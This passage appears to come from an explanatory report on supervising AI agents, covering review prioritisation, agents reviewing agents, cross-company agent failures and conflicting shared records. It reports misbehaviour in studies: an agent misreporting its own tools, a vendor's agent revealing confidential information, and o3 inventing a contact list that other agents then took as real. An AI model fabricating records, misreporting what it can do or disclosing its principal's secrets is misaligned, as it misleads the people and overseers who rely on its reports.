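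When people can't review every case, the company has to choose which ones to check. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Is Not Review Value* that ranking cases by the chance of an error can waste much of a reviewer's time. They took 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which contained planted errors, and set a limit of 144 reviews. Their alternative score multiplies the chance of an error by how severe it would be and by how readily a reviewer could fix it, then divides by the effort the review takes.

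| How the 144 answers were chosen | Wrong answers among them | Errors fixable from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 72 | 32 |
| Highest risk | 142 | 43 |
| Highest review value | 144 | 102 |

Ranking by risk found almost as many wrong answers as the alternative, but a reviewer couldn't correct most of them from the material at hand. The alternative left every answer that overstated the scope of a claim unreviewed, because those are hard to fix. By Park and colleagues' own weighting, it also left more serious error unreviewed than ranking by risk did. They set the scores for severity and ease of repair themselves, and half the answers in their test were wrong, which is rare in real workloads.

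For payments, preventing a loss matters more than correcting the error, since a reviewer can hold a suspicious payment without knowing the right account. The equivalent score is the expected loss prevented per minute of review. Suppose a £500 payment has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and a 5-minute review catches half of such errors. The review prevents a loss of £75 on average, or £15 a minute. A £5,150 payment has only a 5 percent chance of being wrong, but a 10-minute phone call catches 80 percent of such errors. The call prevents a loss of £206 on average, or about £21 a minute. Ranking by this score puts the £5,150 payment first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

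The same reasoning applies to testing agents before deployment. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, replayed 824 recorded trials of an airline customer-service agent in 70 scenarios. Testing every scenario equally often used 34 percent of the test budget on scenarios in which the agent never failed. A method that prioritized likely and serious failures, and adjusted as results came in, used only 2.8 percent on them. Its advantage shrank as the budget approached the full set of trials.

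Any ranking can miss what its designers didn't think of. If a new type of fraud gets a low score, nobody reviews it, so nobody discovers that the score is wrong. A reviewer with time for 20 cases a day might take 16 from the top of the ranking and 4 at random from the rest. The random cases will usually be fine, which makes them easy to cut in a busy week, but they help the company find out what the ranking misses.

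Grouping similar cases saves the most time when many share one cause. The 24 payments that failed when the hypothetical bank changed its format need one diagnosis, and diagnosing them together might take 15 minutes instead of two hours. But one of the 24 may have failed for another reason, such as a closed account. Software should therefore group cases by the facts that affect the decision, including the error code, the supplier's account and any recent change to it, and not just by a shared label such as "payment failed".

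### Agents reviewing agents

The remaining option is to have other agents review the work. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should completely replace human reviewers for routine software changes. It also argues that agents already write review comments as good as those of trained reviewers, and that requiring a person to read everything an agent produces creates a bottleneck and provides only the appearance of assurance. The queue arithmetic supports the point about the bottleneck.

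Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) delegated some of their supervision to agents, especially reviewing. They still often read the work themselves after several rounds of agent review. One reason they gave was that "agents and humans catch different types of errors." They also kept some supervision for themselves so that they would still understand their own projects.

How well one agent reviews another depends on whether they make different mistakes. Two agents built on the same model learned from the same data in the same way, so whatever misleads one will probably mislead the other. Suppose the hypothetical invoice agent makes six errors a week, and a reviewing agent with none of the same blind spots misses 10 percent of them, or 0.6 a week on average. If half of the six errors come from a misreading that both agents share, the reviewer misses all three of those and 10 percent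 of the other three, for an average of 3.3 a week.

Different models also often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, since two random guesses among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Agents also tend to move toward other agents' answers, so a reviewing agent that sees the first agent's conclusion is more likely to accept it. Reid and colleagues recommend mixing models and collecting each agent's opinion before it sees the others'.

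Giving the reviewing agent different evidence probably helps more. Even a weaker program could catch a forged change of account by comparing the new number with the bank's list of past payments. The same applies to automated checks on work that one agent passes to another. People should then review a sample of what the reviewing agent approved, because the errors it missed won't appear among its objections.

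### Agents that work for different parties

So far, all the agents have belonged to one company, which can inspect them. But the manufacturer can't read the instructions or records of a supplier's agent, and the supplier may want a different result.

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues studied this arrangement in more than 2,500 recorded runs for *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026). They wrote 488 scenarios in eight families, including legal work, customer records, security incidents, commerce and contract negotiation. Each agent ran in its own isolated container with private documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by message. No agent could finish the task alone. In some scenarios the parties shared a goal, and in others their interests partly or wholly conflicted. The agents used recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

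The researchers compared what each agent said with what its container recorded, and sorted the failures into 20 types:

| Category | Types | An example from the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and delegation | 5 | An agent with web access told the others it had none, because one of its tools had failed |
| Grounding and consistent records | 5 | A legal agent reported an expert's report as "not provided" without asking the agent that held it |
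| Verification | 4 | A buyer's agent noticed that a merchant's stock claim contradicted a public record, then accepted the claim |
| Conduct and loyalty | 6 | A vendor's agent revealed the confidential cause of an outage during a settlement |

Whether agents contacted each other depended mostly on the wording of the task. If the instructions named documents that another agent held, agents asked for them. Otherwise, they often ignored the directory of available agents. No agent was observed going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, so one unreliable participant could mislead the whole group.

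These problems were often not visible in the final result. In the outage dispute, both sides filed matching settlements of $24,000 that passed all ten outcome checks, but the vendor's agent scored 4 out of 10 for conduct because of the disclosure. In contract negotiations, 73 of 175 valid agreements matched perfectly but left unclaimed gains that both sides could have shared.

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that nothing in the messaging protocol reconciles what two agents believe or what they file. The protocol delivers a statement from one agent to another, but it has no access to either side's private records and doesn't require the recipient to change anything. In one security scenario, an analyst's agent had evidence that an attack came through one server, while the lead agent had isolated another. The analyst's agent objected and named the right server in its written account, but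 entered the wrong one in the field for the isolated server. When the researchers replaced the protocol with a direct relay, results didn't change systematically.

In one successful negotiation, the buyer's agent sent the exact terms it was about to file and refused to file anything that didn't match the seller's copy. A protocol could go further than these did and require that step. Suppose the packaging supplier's agent recorded 400 cartons shipped and the invented manufacturer's agent recorded 380 received. A shared settlement system could block the payment until both sides file the same number, and send any mismatch to a named person at each company. It still couldn't establish that the number is right, because both agents might file 400 while 20 cartons are missing.

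The study is better evidence that these failures exist than of how common they are. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose problems, and analysis agents did much of the sorting, with people checking the cases that mattered most.

### When a shared record is wrong

Agents that share files can also reinforce a mistake without exchanging messages about it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a workspace. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people for an event. It asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each spent more than eight hours on it before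 a person ended the search.

Newer models might well notice that the file is empty. But a person or agent who finds a record usually can't tell whether someone verified it or an agent made it up. When shared records gradually stop matching reality, Reid and colleagues call it "shared-understanding drift". They recommend marking each record with its creator and the evidence for it, and regularly checking important facts against an outside source. The AI Village already used models from different developers, and that wasn't enough to prevent the problem.

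In the hypothetical manufacturer's records, a supplier's bank account might have the note "confirmed by phone on March 3 by a named clerk" or "copied by the agent from an email". An agent that later finds the second note should not treat the account as confirmed, even if ten payments have gone to it since.

### Several supervisors, one set of records

Correct records can still conflict when several people's agents change them. The simplest remedy is to give each agent a separate part of the work. Of the 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed, 11 did this. One had found that sorting out overlapping changes took longer than doing the jobs one after another.

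Separation isn't always possible, because departments need the same facts. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, give the example of an order system in which "cancelled" covers both orders that customers cancel and orders that close because nobody paid in time. The company decides to call the second kind "expired", so one agent updates the order service while another updates the software that customers use. If the second agent works from the old definition, the two pieces fail when used together, even though each is correct by its own definition.

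Version numbers catch many such conflicts. Suppose the purchasing manager's agent raises the agreed carton price from £12.50 to £12.75 at 10:05. The accounts agent read the order at 10:00 and submits the payment at 10:10 with the version number it read. The payment system finds a newer version and rejects the request. Without this check, the company would pay £100 too little for 400 cartons. The same check stops an agent from overwriting another agent's edit that it hasn't read.

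A version number can't determine which value is right. For that, the company has to decide which record counts for each fact and who may settle a dispute about it:

| Fact in the invented case | Record that counts | Who settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed price and charges | Purchase order | Purchasing manager |
| Goods received | Warehouse system | Warehouse manager |
| Supplier's bank account | Verified supplier record | Head of accounts payable |
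| Whether the money has gone | Bank's ledger | The bank |

Naming one owner for an agent doesn't settle who can approve its changes, since the head of accounts payable can be responsible for payments without having the authority to change a price. Wang and Liu distinguish companies where one person can accept the remaining risk of a change from those where several people must each accept it. The number of approvals on a form doesn't show which kind of company it is. Five managers may sign while a director can overrule them all, or a single compliance officer may have a veto that nobody can waive. The distinction matters when an agent has received one approval and must determine whether it is enough, though Wang and Liu present their scheme as a theory that still needs testing.

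No record can resolve a conflict over goals. Suppose the treasurer's agent delays every payment until the end of the month to keep cash in the bank, while the purchasing manager's agent pays early to get a 2 percent discount. Both follow their instructions. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that agents' goals can't always all be satisfied, so somebody may have to adjudicate when negotiation fails. If nobody does, the agent that acts first gets its way, because a payment is hard to take back.

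The invented company could hold the payment in such disputes until the finance director decides. But the discount expires while the payment waits, which favors the treasurer. The director should therefore set a rule in advance, such as taking any discount worth more than £50 if the company's cash is above an agreed minimum. The agents can then settle most cases without the director.
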